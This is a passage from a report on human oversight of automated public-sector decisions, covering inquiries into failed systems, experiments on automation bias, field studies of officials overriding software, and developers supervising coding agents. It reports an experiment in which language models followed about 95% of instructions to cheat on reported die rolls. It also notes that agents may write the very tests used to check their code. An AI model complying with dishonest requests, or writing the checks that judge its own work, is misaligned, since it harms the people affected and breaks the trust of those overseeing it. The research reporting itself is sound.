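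When Parliament quashed subpostmasters' convictions en masse, it left out those from prosecutions by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefit-advance model. The DWP had prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters over benefit fraud. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reported in July that the department's review of these cases was still unfinished.

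Few individuals have faced consequences, which have fallen mostly on taxpayers. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission found in March 2026 that two of the six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled officials preparing the Cabinet submission, and the other had misled the Ombudsman. The commission referred neither for prosecution, partly because their key admissions are inadmissible in a criminal court. Dutch prosecutors decided in 2021 not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. British police are investigating people connected with Horizon, but said in 2025 that trials might not start until 2028.

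### Two systems stopped earlier

The Netherlands also had two fraud-detection systems that were stopped before either caused comparable harm. SyRI (System Risk Indication) combined government data, such as work, tax, housing and benefits records, to flag people for investigation. Local authorities used it in poor neighbourhoods. The government refused to reveal how SyRI calculated risk, arguing that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection.

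Civil rights groups sued, and in February 2020 The Hague District Court struck down the legislation behind SyRI. It held that SyRI was too secret for anyone to check whether its intrusion into private life was justified. The state had to justify the system, so the claimants didn't have to find a person whom SyRI had wrongly accused. In the Dutch benefits scandal during the same years, the burden of proof had fallen on the parents.

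SyRI was also easier to challenge than the childcare risk model because it had its own legal basis, which anyone could read and contest in court. The childcare model was an internal tool that few people outside the tax authority knew about. A public register of government algorithms, which the Netherlands now has, might have helped.

Amsterdam stopped its own system without a lawsuit. The city planned to use a model called Smart Check to choose which welfare applications its staff should investigate for errors or fraud. It left nationality and gender out of the model, chose a type whose workings people could inspect, and tested it for bias. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes what happened. The first version wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch citizens. Engineers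 adjusted the training data to correct this, but in a 2023 trial on real applications the model wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often. It also did no better than the caseworkers, and the city abandoned it that November.

Amsterdam could withdraw Smart Check fairly easily because caseworkers were still doing the job, no budget depended on savings from the model, and the city had decided to measure bias before it started. A Robodebt official who proposed stopping would have had to explain a shortfall of several billion dollars in the government's budget plans. However, abandoning Smart Check wasn't necessarily the fairest outcome, since the city's old process could also be biased.

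### Inquiries into newer AI

Official inquiries into newer kinds of AI are still few and small. One British inquiry, in January 2026, dealt with a case involving a language model. On police advice, a safety committee in Birmingham had barred supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a football match in November 2025. The police intelligence cited an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. The chief constable first told MPs that the error came from a web search, then corrected himself and said it came from Microsoft Copilot, an assistant built on a language model.

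The chief inspector of constabulary found several other inaccuracies and concluded that the force had looked for evidence to support a ban it already favoured. Copilot invented the match, but an officer with an open mind might have checked whether it took place. The inquiry is weak evidence about automated administration because it examined one decision rather than a system that makes thousands. However, as in the older cases, nobody carefully checked a convenient output.

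Newer AI could make such failures harder to discover. Robodebt's error was simple enough for a claimant to show with a calculator and for a law professor to explain in an article. But a person flagged by a machine-learning model can't redo the calculation, and a language model may produce a different explanation each time. An agency that tested its system on old cases would still quickly find an error rate like Michigan's 85%.

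### What inquiries cannot count

Inquiries follow scandals, so they show how automated decisions fail but not how often. Many agencies calculate taxes and pensions automatically every day without scandal, and their systems don't prompt inquiries.

Because inquiries usually examine only systems that failed, it is hard to identify causes from them. Imagine 1,000 automated systems, of which 700 have no independent check on a random sample of decisions. Four of the 1,000 cause scandals, and inquiries find that all four lacked the check. Even if the check made no difference, there would be a 24% chance (0.7⁴) of this result, so it is not strong evidence that the check prevents scandals. A researcher would also need to know how the other 996 systems worked. Hindsight adds to the problem, because an investigator who knows the outcome will find the one email that predicted it, but well-run departments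 also receive warnings, many of them mistaken.

The selection can also hide failures. All four scandals came to light in countries with independent courts and a free press, and all involved people who were asked for money or accused of a crime. A system that wrongly refuses a benefit leaves less evidence, especially since applicants may not know that software was involved or that they were entitled to the money. Counting scandals is therefore an unreliable way to estimate the failure rate, and the result could be too high or too low. To estimate the rate reliably, researchers have to observe people supervising software before anyone knows whether the software will fail.

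## Experiments on whether people catch an AI system's mistakes

In an experiment, researchers know in advance which of the software's answers are wrong, so they can count how many of those errors people catch. They also have to count how often people accept correct answers, because a reviewer could catch every mistake by rejecting everything. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) ranks the aims of oversight by difficulty. The easiest is taking over when a system fails, the next is detecting its errors, and the hardest is relying on it well enough that the person and the system do better together than either would alone. In experiments, people catch a fair share of errors but seldom outperform a good system working by itself.

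### Risk scores and stereotypes

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked 554 online workers to predict whether defendants would reoffend or miss their court date if released before trial. Some workers saw a statistical model's risk score, but they still predicted less accurately than the model alone and couldn't judge how accurate the model or their own predictions were. A high score also raised their estimates more when the defendant was black, and a low score reduced them more when the defendant was white. An audit of the model alone could not have found this extra bias, because it came from the people reading the score.

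*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants read a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. In the second, with 904 people, participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

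The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and didn't find this selective acceptance. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, which came shortly before the experiment, had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants may already have differed from the earlier participants before the scandal.

In Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen's *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), Dutch police officers using a mock predictive policing system were selective in a different way, following its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition. Such reviewers will correct a recommendation that surprises them, but not an error they would have made themselves. This is a particular problem for software trained on past officials' decisions, because it may have the same prejudices as its reviewers.

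### Professionals who knew that a system discriminated

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct an AI system after being warned that it discriminated. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) first had 528 people act as applicants by adding up numbers for five minutes and deciding how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers then trained models to predict from personal details who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly, while the "fair" models ignored both details.

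Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third had a fair model and a third had a generic one. The researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic models as the fair ones. Even when a model clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, but this was enough to change whom they chose. Without AI, they favoured women. With a fair model that preference disappeared, and with a generic model they discriminated against women. The generic models also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair ones did not reduce nationality bias.

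Gaudeul and colleagues interpret this as reluctance to use algorithms rather than automation bias, which fits the 55% figure. They also found that the professionals' own preferences affected their choices equally with and without AI. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's summary of the experiment, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

The payments make the result harder to interpret. The professionals earned more when the applicants they chose performed well, and most would have earned more by following either kind of model than by deciding for themselves, so the discriminatory advice was also profitable. The experiment shows that a warning didn't make people give up money for fairness, not that they failed to notice a mistake. In interviews afterwards, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and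 they asked for better guidance on when to override a recommendation. Reviewers in a department that rewards them for savings would probably behave the same way.

### Doctors and court staff with AI advice

Most of the recent trials have involved doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes one in Pakistan in 2025. Forty-four doctors, all with 20 hours of training in using AI critically, diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers put serious errors into three of the six suggestions. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who were given only correct suggestions. The difference was 14 percentage points after adjustment. Because only half of the first group's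 suggestions were wrong, the drop on those cases was presumably about twice as large.

Experience gives people some protection against an AI system's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

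| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Neither of these studies had a group working without AI, so they can't show whether bad advice left doctors worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports another simulated study, with 223 health professionals, that did make that comparison. Correct advice helped a great deal, but wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below what they achieved unaided.

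When an AI system is usually right, people can gain more from its correct answers than they lose from its mistakes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology doctors answer 16 questions each. The doctors first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a language-model system that cites medical sources, and could revise their own. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

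In 48 cases, the doctor was initially right and CORA was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The researchers didn't assign good and bad citations at random, so some doctors may have changed their minds first and then read the sources generously. Even so, a reviewer needs to do more than check that a source exists and looks relevant.

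AI advice can also do more harm than good among experts. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made 560 AI-supported estimates of the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. The advice moved 67 of them across an important threshold, and 38 of those changes were from right to wrong. Time pressure did not make such errors more frequent, but it seemed to make them larger.

People can't easily tell when advice has misled them. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* tested 185 medical students. After using AI, 65 became more accurate and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did the students whose accuracy didn't change. A department therefore learns little from asking its staff whether a system helps them.

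The best results come from a task in which reviewers can check the AI's answer against a document. In American courts, a person who doesn't respond to a lawsuit can lose by default, but the court should still check that the plaintiff has met the legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant, built with judges and court attorneys, that assesses each requirement and cites the relevant documents. On requirements that involved long document searches, it reduced reviewers' errors by up to 62% and their time by up to 34%. The average gains were smaller, but the results show that AI can strengthen a check that overworked courts do badly. That check protects people who never responded, the same kind of people whom Robodebt and MiDAS treated as guilty.

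### When a reviewer makes a good system worse

In a 2024 trial, 50 American doctors diagnosed patients from written descriptions, and half of the doctors had access to GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Later trials found clearer benefits for doctors, but *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that doctors using AI still did not necessarily do better than the AI alone.

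In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analyzed 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to gain when people were better at the task than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better.

A reviewer can catch many errors and still lower accuracy. Suppose a reviewer working alone is right in 70% of cases. She accepts the software's advice 64% of the time when she is wrong and it is right, and keeps her own answer 65% of the time when she is right and it is wrong. These rates are close to those of the doctors using CORA. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the software is equally likely to be right on cases she finds easy and cases she finds hard.

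| Software is right | Final decisions right | Effect compared with the reviewer alone | Effect compared with the software alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | −3 points | +17 points |
| 70% | 76% | +6 points | +6 points |
| 90% | 85% | +15 points | −5 points |

In the last row, the software gets 100 of every 1,000 cases wrong. The reviewer corrects about 45 of these but makes wrong about 97 of the 900 that the software got right. An office that counted only the corrections would think the review was working well. Both effects come from the reviewer trusting her own judgement, so telling her to be more sceptical of the software would lead her to correct more errors but also introduce more.

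The office still has reason to keep the reviewer. She may catch rare errors that do enormous harm, and somebody has to notice if the software's accuracy drops from 90% to 50%. But it may be better for her to investigate fewer cases properly, with evidence the software didn't have, than to give a second opinion on all of them.

### What helps reviewers

Explaining the AI's advice is the most popular remedy, but it is among the least effective. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American clinicians advice from a deliberately biased AI model. Without explanations, the advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. With images showing which parts of an X-ray had influenced the model, it still reduced accuracy by 9.1 points, and the 2.2-point improvement could have been due to chance. Explanations had no effect on the Dutch police officers' trust either. Researchers writing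 in The Parliament Magazine report that people did not learn to disregard poor advice even after an explanation and several rounds of practice, though they also mention British child welfare experts who did correct an algorithm's errors.

Confidence scores help people decide when to rely on a system, but may not improve their decisions. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an experiment in which online workers guessed whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants who saw the model's confidence followed its predictions more when those predictions were more likely to be right. Their accuracy did not improve, because knowing that the model's confidence was low didn't tell them the right answer.

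General training is not enough, since the Pakistani doctors had 20 hours of it and still followed wrong suggestions. The training may have reduced the problem, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Training can also increase use without necessarily improving judgement. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) randomly divided 1,559 Pakistani judges into three groups and found that training on a specific AI assistant made judges more likely to adopt it.

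Letting people practice with failures looks more promising. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people trained to run a simulated process plant with an automated adviser. Those who saw the adviser fail a few times during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, but this didn't remove the risk of following bad advice. With so few participants, the size of the benefit is uncertain.

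Making people decide before they see the advice also helps. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and other ways of slowing people down on 199 participants. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did, but participants liked the most effective designs least. Deciding first is only a partial remedy, because the doctors using CORA also answered first and still gave up about a third of their right answers when CORA was wrong.

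Whether accountability helps people catch an AI system's mistakes depends on what they are accountable for. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), a flight-simulator study, participants who expected to answer for their accuracy or overall performance missed fewer problems and followed fewer wrong instructions. A benefits office that holds its staff to a daily target for closed cases instead gives them a reason to approve whatever the system recommends.

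Screen design also affects how many errors people correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. If approving a decision takes one click and rejecting it takes a written justification, an office will get more approvals, whatever the quality of the decisions. Requiring an equally long note for a random share of approvals would be a simple way to reduce this difference in effort.

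### Asking a machine to cheat

In the experiments so far, the software made the mistakes, but the person in charge can also want a wrong answer. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so reporting a two as a six earned four extra cents. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had to delegate the reporting to a simple program, and the way they instructed it made a large difference to how much they cheated.

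| How people reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By writing a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| By choosing examples for the program to learn from | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

To cheat by writing rules, a person has to specify that a two should be reported as a six, whereas with the dial they can ask for profit and leave the method to the program. The figure for the dial exaggerates the difference somewhat, because only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so people choosing at random would have picked it 14% of the time. But the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues analyzed the reported numbers instead of classifying people as honest or dishonest. A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results among those who delegated.

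When people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating. In the die-roll task, they asked for no more cheating from a machine than from a human agent. Human agents followed only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Language models followed about 95% of them in the die-roll task and 60% in a game about declaring income for tax. Most of the models still cheated when given a general reminder about fairness. The most effective safeguard was to forbid the exact offence at the end of the user's instructions. Companies have since replaced all the models tested (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), so the rates may be very different now.

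Robodebt required a written rule, which lawyers and a compliance officer could read and object to. A department that told an AI agent only to recover as much money as possible might never produce such a rule, and the agent might not object either. An experiment with a few cents at stake can't show that officials would give an agent such an instruction, but it gives departments a reason to write explicit rules where they can and otherwise to list forbidden methods.

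### From the laboratory to the office

Participants in these studies typically worked for about an hour, for small payments, on cases that affected nobody. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks that matched their work, and the studies that did find bias among such experts had much weaker evidence of it. So experiments with online workers probably exaggerate how readily officials would accept bad advice in their first week with a new system. They can't show what happens after a year, when officials may have learned the system's weaknesses or stopped checking for mistakes.

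The experiments also contain far more errors than most offices would tolerate. In the set of suggestions that misled the Pakistani doctors, half were wrong, as were 30% of those in the main part of the mammogram study. These high error rates make AI advice look worse overall than it would be in use, but they may make reviewers look better at catching each error. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in pictures resembling luggage X-rays. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. If checking benefit decisions works the same way, reviewers will miss a larger share of errors as software improves and errors become rarer. Planting known errors among the cases might then improve detection as well as measure it, because reviewers would encounter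 errors more often.

Newer language models make fewer mistakes than the ones in these trials, but the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. People doing real work also have other information to rely on. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in working clinics, where some doctors received a chatbot's assessment before seeing the patient. A statistical classifier could not distinguish their notes from those of doctors who hadn't received one. The doctors don't seem to have copied the chatbot, perhaps because they had the patient in front of them. However, an official reviewing a benefit claim usually has only the file.

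## Field studies of how officials and users supervise AI systems at work

From 2014 to 2019, counsellors at Polish job centres interviewed unemployed people in person and entered their answers into a profiling tool, which scored 24 items and put each person in one of three groups. People in the lowest group, about a third of the total, lost access to most forms of help and had no right of appeal. Counsellors could change the result, but Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, report that they did so in only 0.58% of cases.

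To overrule the software, a counsellor had to type a justification that the ministry could inspect, and the screen displayed a warning that the system recorded every change. Counsellors also had little time. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for each counsellor, and in 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes at most. Trust in the tool doesn't seem to explain why counsellors left its decisions in place, because 44% of staff told an official evaluation that it was useless in their daily work, according to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019). A later study of the same tool, *How context matters* (2025), likewise finds that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology all affect how well frontline staff can supervise such a system.

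The 0.58% also leaves out much of what counsellors did. The form listed 22 reasons why someone might struggle to find work, but homelessness wasn't one of them. One counsellor would tick "too much competition" for homeless clients whose only problem seemed to be the missing address. Another approach was to make sure that such clients ended up in the lowest group whatever their score. Counsellors could determine the result by choosing the answers, without overruling it. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) says that for many clerks the computer made the decision, while others treated its result as one part of a wider assessment.

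The correction came from outside the job centres. A digital rights group campaigned against the tool, and the human rights commissioner took the case to the Constitutional Court, which ruled against the law behind the tool in 2018. The government dropped it a year later.

### Judges who went their own way

In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider risk scores in bail decisions. The default for low- and moderate-risk defendants became release without monetary bail, but judges could depart from it. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculate that full compliance would have raised the release rate for these defendants by 37 percentage points. It rose by four, from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the reform. The median judge overruled the default about two-thirds of the time. The Intercept (2020) reports that nobody oversaw how judges used the scores and that judges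 faced no penalty for ignoring them.

Virginia adopted a risk score in 2002 to recommend alternatives to jail or prison for the lowest-risk quarter of certain nonviolent offenders. The median judge followed about 40% of these recommendations. The share of eligible offenders who avoided jail or prison, or got a shorter jail term instead of prison, fell from 34% to 33%.

The score still affected sentences. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared offenders just on either side of the cutoff for a leniency recommendation, who were otherwise nearly alike. Those who just qualified were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges punished people with low scores less and people with high scores more, and the total amount of punishment did not fall.

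Judges also tended to be more lenient toward young defendants than the score recommended. The score rated them as risky, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. If judges had followed every recommendation, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, but it rose by four. This looks like a defensible use of discretion, since the score measured only the risk of reoffending and a sentence also depends on blame. In Kentucky, however, Albright finds that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk level, which suggests that discretion can also reintroduce prejudice.

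Virginia's judges appeared to use the scores less over the years, rather than becoming steadily more dependent on them. The legislature still didn't get the results it wanted. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) find no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. The judges had kept control, and they had their own aims and worries about reappointment. Albright suggests that a lenient recommendation gives a judge "cover" if a released defendant commits a crime. The same incentive could lead a benefits official to follow a harsh recommendation, because an official who wrongly overrules the software has nobody else to blame.

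### Screeners who corrected a faulty score

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Screeners decide which calls to investigate, and since August 2016 a tool has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20. The tool marked the riskiest cases as "mandatory" investigations, which a screener could decline only with a supervisor's approval. A technical fault caused some scores to be calculated from wrong inputs, often a zero where a family had a history.

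This gave researchers a set of outputs known to be wrong, which field studies almost never have. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and examined the screeners' decisions. Screeners declined to investigate 34% of all cases marked mandatory, and 43% of those marked mandatory by mistake. They did better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and about 30% of the rest. The visits that followed supported these decisions, as social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

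The recalculated score is only an estimate of risk, and a screener who followed a mistaken flag may have heard something on the call that justified a visit. Even so, the pattern is hard to explain unless screeners were using other information. The county's records system still showed them the correct family history, and they had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether screeners who start the job with the tool already in place would do as well, but their data can't answer this.

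The screeners corrected individual scores that looked wrong, but apparently didn't discover the fault because each of them saw only separate cases, not the pattern across them. A county that tracked when its screeners disagreed with the tool, and which inputs those cases had in common, might have found the problem sooner.

### Why the override rate is ambiguous

| Setting | How often people overruled the software |
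|---|---|
| Polish job centres | 0.58% of profiles |
| Allegheny hotline | 34% of "mandatory" flags |
| Virginia sentencing (median judge) | About 60% of recommendations for leniency |
| Kentucky bail (median judge) | About two-thirds of default releases |

The rate of changes alone can't show whether officials deferred too much, as the first row might suggest, or exercised healthy independence, as the last might. Supervisors changed 0.58% of the Polish tool's results, or 58 in 10,000. If the tool got 60 of those 10,000 wrong, its supervisors may have been close to perfect. If it got 1,000 wrong, they corrected fewer than 6% of the errors even if every change was right. A high rate has at least three possible explanations: officials may be correcting a bad tool, ignoring a good one, or pursuing a different goal from the legislature that introduced it. All three probably happened to some extent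 in Kentucky and Virginia.

A more useful figure is the difference between how often people overrule wrong outputs and how often they overrule right ones. Allegheny could calculate something close to this only because of an accident. An office could calculate it deliberately by properly investigating a random sample of outputs. Without such a sample, a minister who sets a target for overrides will probably see it met but learn nothing about errors.

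### An agency that could not check its own process

Analysts at Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, search for candidates on a commercial platform called TalentClue, review the profiles it returns, and send employers a shortlist. The agency couldn't have produced an override rate. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from September 2017 to September 2022.

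The audit found that women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and a similar share, 49.8%, of those hired. But analysts shortlisted women less often than men for some types of job. For jobs paying between €15,000 and €24,000, they shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men. For full-time jobs, the rates were 9.00% and 11.87%. People aged 55 and over were missing from the data, although they make up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The audit could not establish whether the agency had failed to reach them or somebody had cut them from the dataset.

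The available evidence also didn't show whether the analysts, the platform or the mix of candidates caused the gaps between men and women. Analysts kept no record of their search terms, their filters or their reasons for leaving someone out, and the platform didn't record whom it had excluded. The vendor kept its ranking method secret from both the agency and the auditors. The data also lacked candidates' skills and experience, so legitimate differences between candidates might explain some of the gaps. Although people always made the final choice of candidates, which formally made this an advisory system under human control, the agency had no way to notice a fault in it or determine who was responsible.

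The shortlisting gap between men and women narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Shortlisting rates for both sexes roughly halved over the same years, from about 18% to 9%, which by itself would have cut the gap to a little over three points. Something else must have changed, but nobody recorded a deliberate fix. Galdón-Clavell concludes that such systems need continuous evaluation. Her firm, Eticas, sells audits, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but a single audit in either year would clearly have misled the city about the other.

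### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

An AI agent changes the job of supervision because it may take hundreds of actions on one task. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked its user to approve each action unless the user turned this off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined logs to see how people's habits differ with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. At 750 sessions, the figure was above 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.)

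Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching for trouble, which would be a better use of people's attention. That is plausible, since someone who approves each action has little need to interrupt. But the rise in interruptions is not large, a point The Decoder emphasized when it reported that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Many interruptions also have little to do with safety. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

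Another weakness of the comparison is that people with 750 sessions are the ones who kept using the product. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always let the agent run freely and the other 80 never do. If 50 of the cautious users quit, the share who let it run freely doubles to 40%, even though nobody has changed their habits. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more interruptions. Anthropic acknowledges this second problem and adds that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release.

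Later figures from Anthropic suggest that people choose what to check closely. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved nearly all requests to carry out a single action but rejected more than a third of the agent's proposed plans. A plan is short, comes before the work and is written for a person to read. After dozens of requests to run routine commands, it is easy to approve the next one without checking it, and in a test with paid programmers, few noticed when the request was for something plainly dangerous.

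Anthropic responded by handing most approvals to another automated check, which blocks risky actions and allows the rest. It made this the default for many users in August 2026 and extended it to most of its apps in the autumn. In sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious unintended harm was more common under manual approval than under the automated check. This is weak evidence by itself because users could choose their own setting and may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, a problem that random assignment would remove. Users who stop approving actions are still supervising the agent if they read its plan and results. If they leave that to the software too, they have delegated the supervision as well, and someone else has to review how well the automated check works.

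### How developers supervise agents

Logs can show that a user did nothing for ten minutes, but not whether she was watching. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) instead draws on interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also work.

Most of these developers rarely watched an agent while it ran. Beforehand, they listed things the agent must never delete, broke the work into small pieces and argued with the agent over its plan. Afterwards, they reviewed the code and ran tests. They checked more closely when more was at stake. One developer read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, because colleagues would rely on him to know how it worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype.

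Developers also took shortcuts when checking agents' work. Some treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, even though the agent might have written the tests. Some gained confidence when two agents gave similar answers, though two agents can make the same mistake. The shortcuts were riskiest where a developer knew least. One developer shipped a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He said he had reviewed every line of the code and "they looked legit".

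These were experienced people with small tasks, generous budgets and tools for comparing versions of the code, so they probably supervise agents under better conditions than most officials will. Their methods may not carry over. A developer who stops approving each step can still run the program to see whether it works. If an agent in a benefits office refuses a claim, there is often no equivalent test, and the claimant may run short of money before anyone looks at the result. Approving less often is reasonable where somebody can check the work well later and undo any damage, but in an office that can't do both, it just reduces supervision.

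### Skill that fades with disuse

Several of the developers said that code they hadn't written was harder to understand. One spent a long time working out how to change a font size. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem with automation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, mainly watching the system and taking over when it fails. But people get worse at work they no longer do, and they have to take over when something unusual has happened and the job needs more skill than normal. A very reliable system may therefore need the best-trained operators, although its owner will see little reason to pay for the training.

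Bainbridge also noticed that the first people to supervise an automated plant relied on skills they had learned by running it by hand, which their successors wouldn't have. The Allegheny screeners were in that first generation. An office can lose these skills through turnover alone. If 15% of its staff leave each year, only about 20% of the original staff will remain after ten years.

The most discussed recent evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to help find growths in the bowel. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4%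 of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% of the 648 later ones.

Critics replied that the before-and-after comparison wasn't randomised and that other things had changed. The centres carried out 1,382 examinations in the later period, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. The patients may also have been different. Examinations with AI found adenomas in 25.3% of cases, also below the earlier rate without AI. Since trials usually find that AI improves detection, lost skill probably doesn't explain the whole fall. Three months seems short for doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose the skill. They may have got used to the AI's prompts and searched less carefully without them, which would matter just as much to the patient but should be easier to reverse.

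Evidence from public administration is much thinner. AUTO-WELF (2025), a research project on automated welfare, reports that caseworkers' tasks and responsibilities often shift when these systems arrive, but a change in tasks doesn't show whether skills have changed. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, 2023) describes a closer case, though from a private accounting firm. The firm stopped using a program for managing fixed assets and found that its accountants could no longer do the work properly without it. Nobody seems to have measured officials' unaided decisions before and after automation, as researchers did with the Polish doctors, although a department could do this fairly cheaply with old files.

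### What an institution needs to take work back

An institution can lose the ability to take work back from software even if its remaining officials are as skilled as ever. Suppose an office uses software to decide a million claims a year and keeps 20 expert reviewers. If a claim takes 20 minutes by hand and a person works 1,500 hours a year, each reviewer can decide 4,500 claims a year. The 20 reviewers could handle 9% of the work, and the office would need about 220 people to replace the software. Refresher courses wouldn't help much, because the office would have to recruit and train some 200 more people while claims piled up.

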